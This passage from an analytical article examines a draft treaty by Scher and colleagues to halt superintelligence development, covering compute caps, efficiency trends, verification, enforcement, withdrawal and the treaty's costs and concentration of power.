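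Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because they want a halt that can last for decades. To keep out a model that now needs 20 times the cap for 30 years, without lowering the cap, governments would have to hold efficiency gains to about 10 per cent a year. Historically, efficiency has tripled each year, a gain of 200 per cent. A single good idea could also close much of the gap. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another idea like that would shrink a 20-fold gap to less than threefold, perhaps with no warning.

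Research leaves far less evidence than a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They suggest interviews, checks on where people work, and auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures might detect a large project, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Interviews would also not detect research done by a language model on a permitted cluster.

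The ban would also face legal problems. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people than the nuclear law does, because much AI research is already public and around 70,000 people attend the field's leading conferences.

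### Who could enforce it

Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council would approve inspections only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on its own territory. Each could also veto a ruling that it had broken the treaty.

To monitor each other, the two countries would therefore have to rely on their own intelligence services and on informants, to whom members would offer protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues chose this deliberately, and much of Cold War arms control also relied on each side's own spying. That approach suited missiles, which are large and take years to build. But by Scher and colleagues' own figures, 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in a little over a day, so the spies would have to find the data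 centre before training started.

If a country or company seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, the draft treaty would let them sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against measured action of this kind. A country outside the treaty would not have made this promise, and striking it could be extremely dangerous if it had nuclear weapons.

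Members could leave with a year's notice, but they would first have to give up or disable their large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are hard to make work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

MIRI expects governments to reach an agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. Later they would warn each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. This is more realistic than signing the whole draft at once, but slower. If efficiency kept tripling every year and the talks took three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the talks began, so the negotiators would need a much lower limit than the one in the draft.

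### Cost and concentration of power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would lose some useful technology, industry and investors would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. They think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify all this, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least that chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A reader who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or who thinks the halt would fail anyway, could reasonably reject the treaty. The drawbacks would also grow as the cap fell, because the treaty would restrict university labs, then small companies, and eventually people with a good computer at home.

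The system would give governments a great deal of power over computing and research, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. Aguirre, whose plan faces the same criticism, says that government control over computing power is safer than a government takeover of the most powerful AI. These comparisons are fair if superintelligence is close, but less persuasive to someone who thinks it is far off, since governments would gain the new powers as soon as the treaty took effect.

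The draft would also concentrate power in some countries. Only members could own large clusters, and the technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips. The United States and China would each have a veto, while the other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them.
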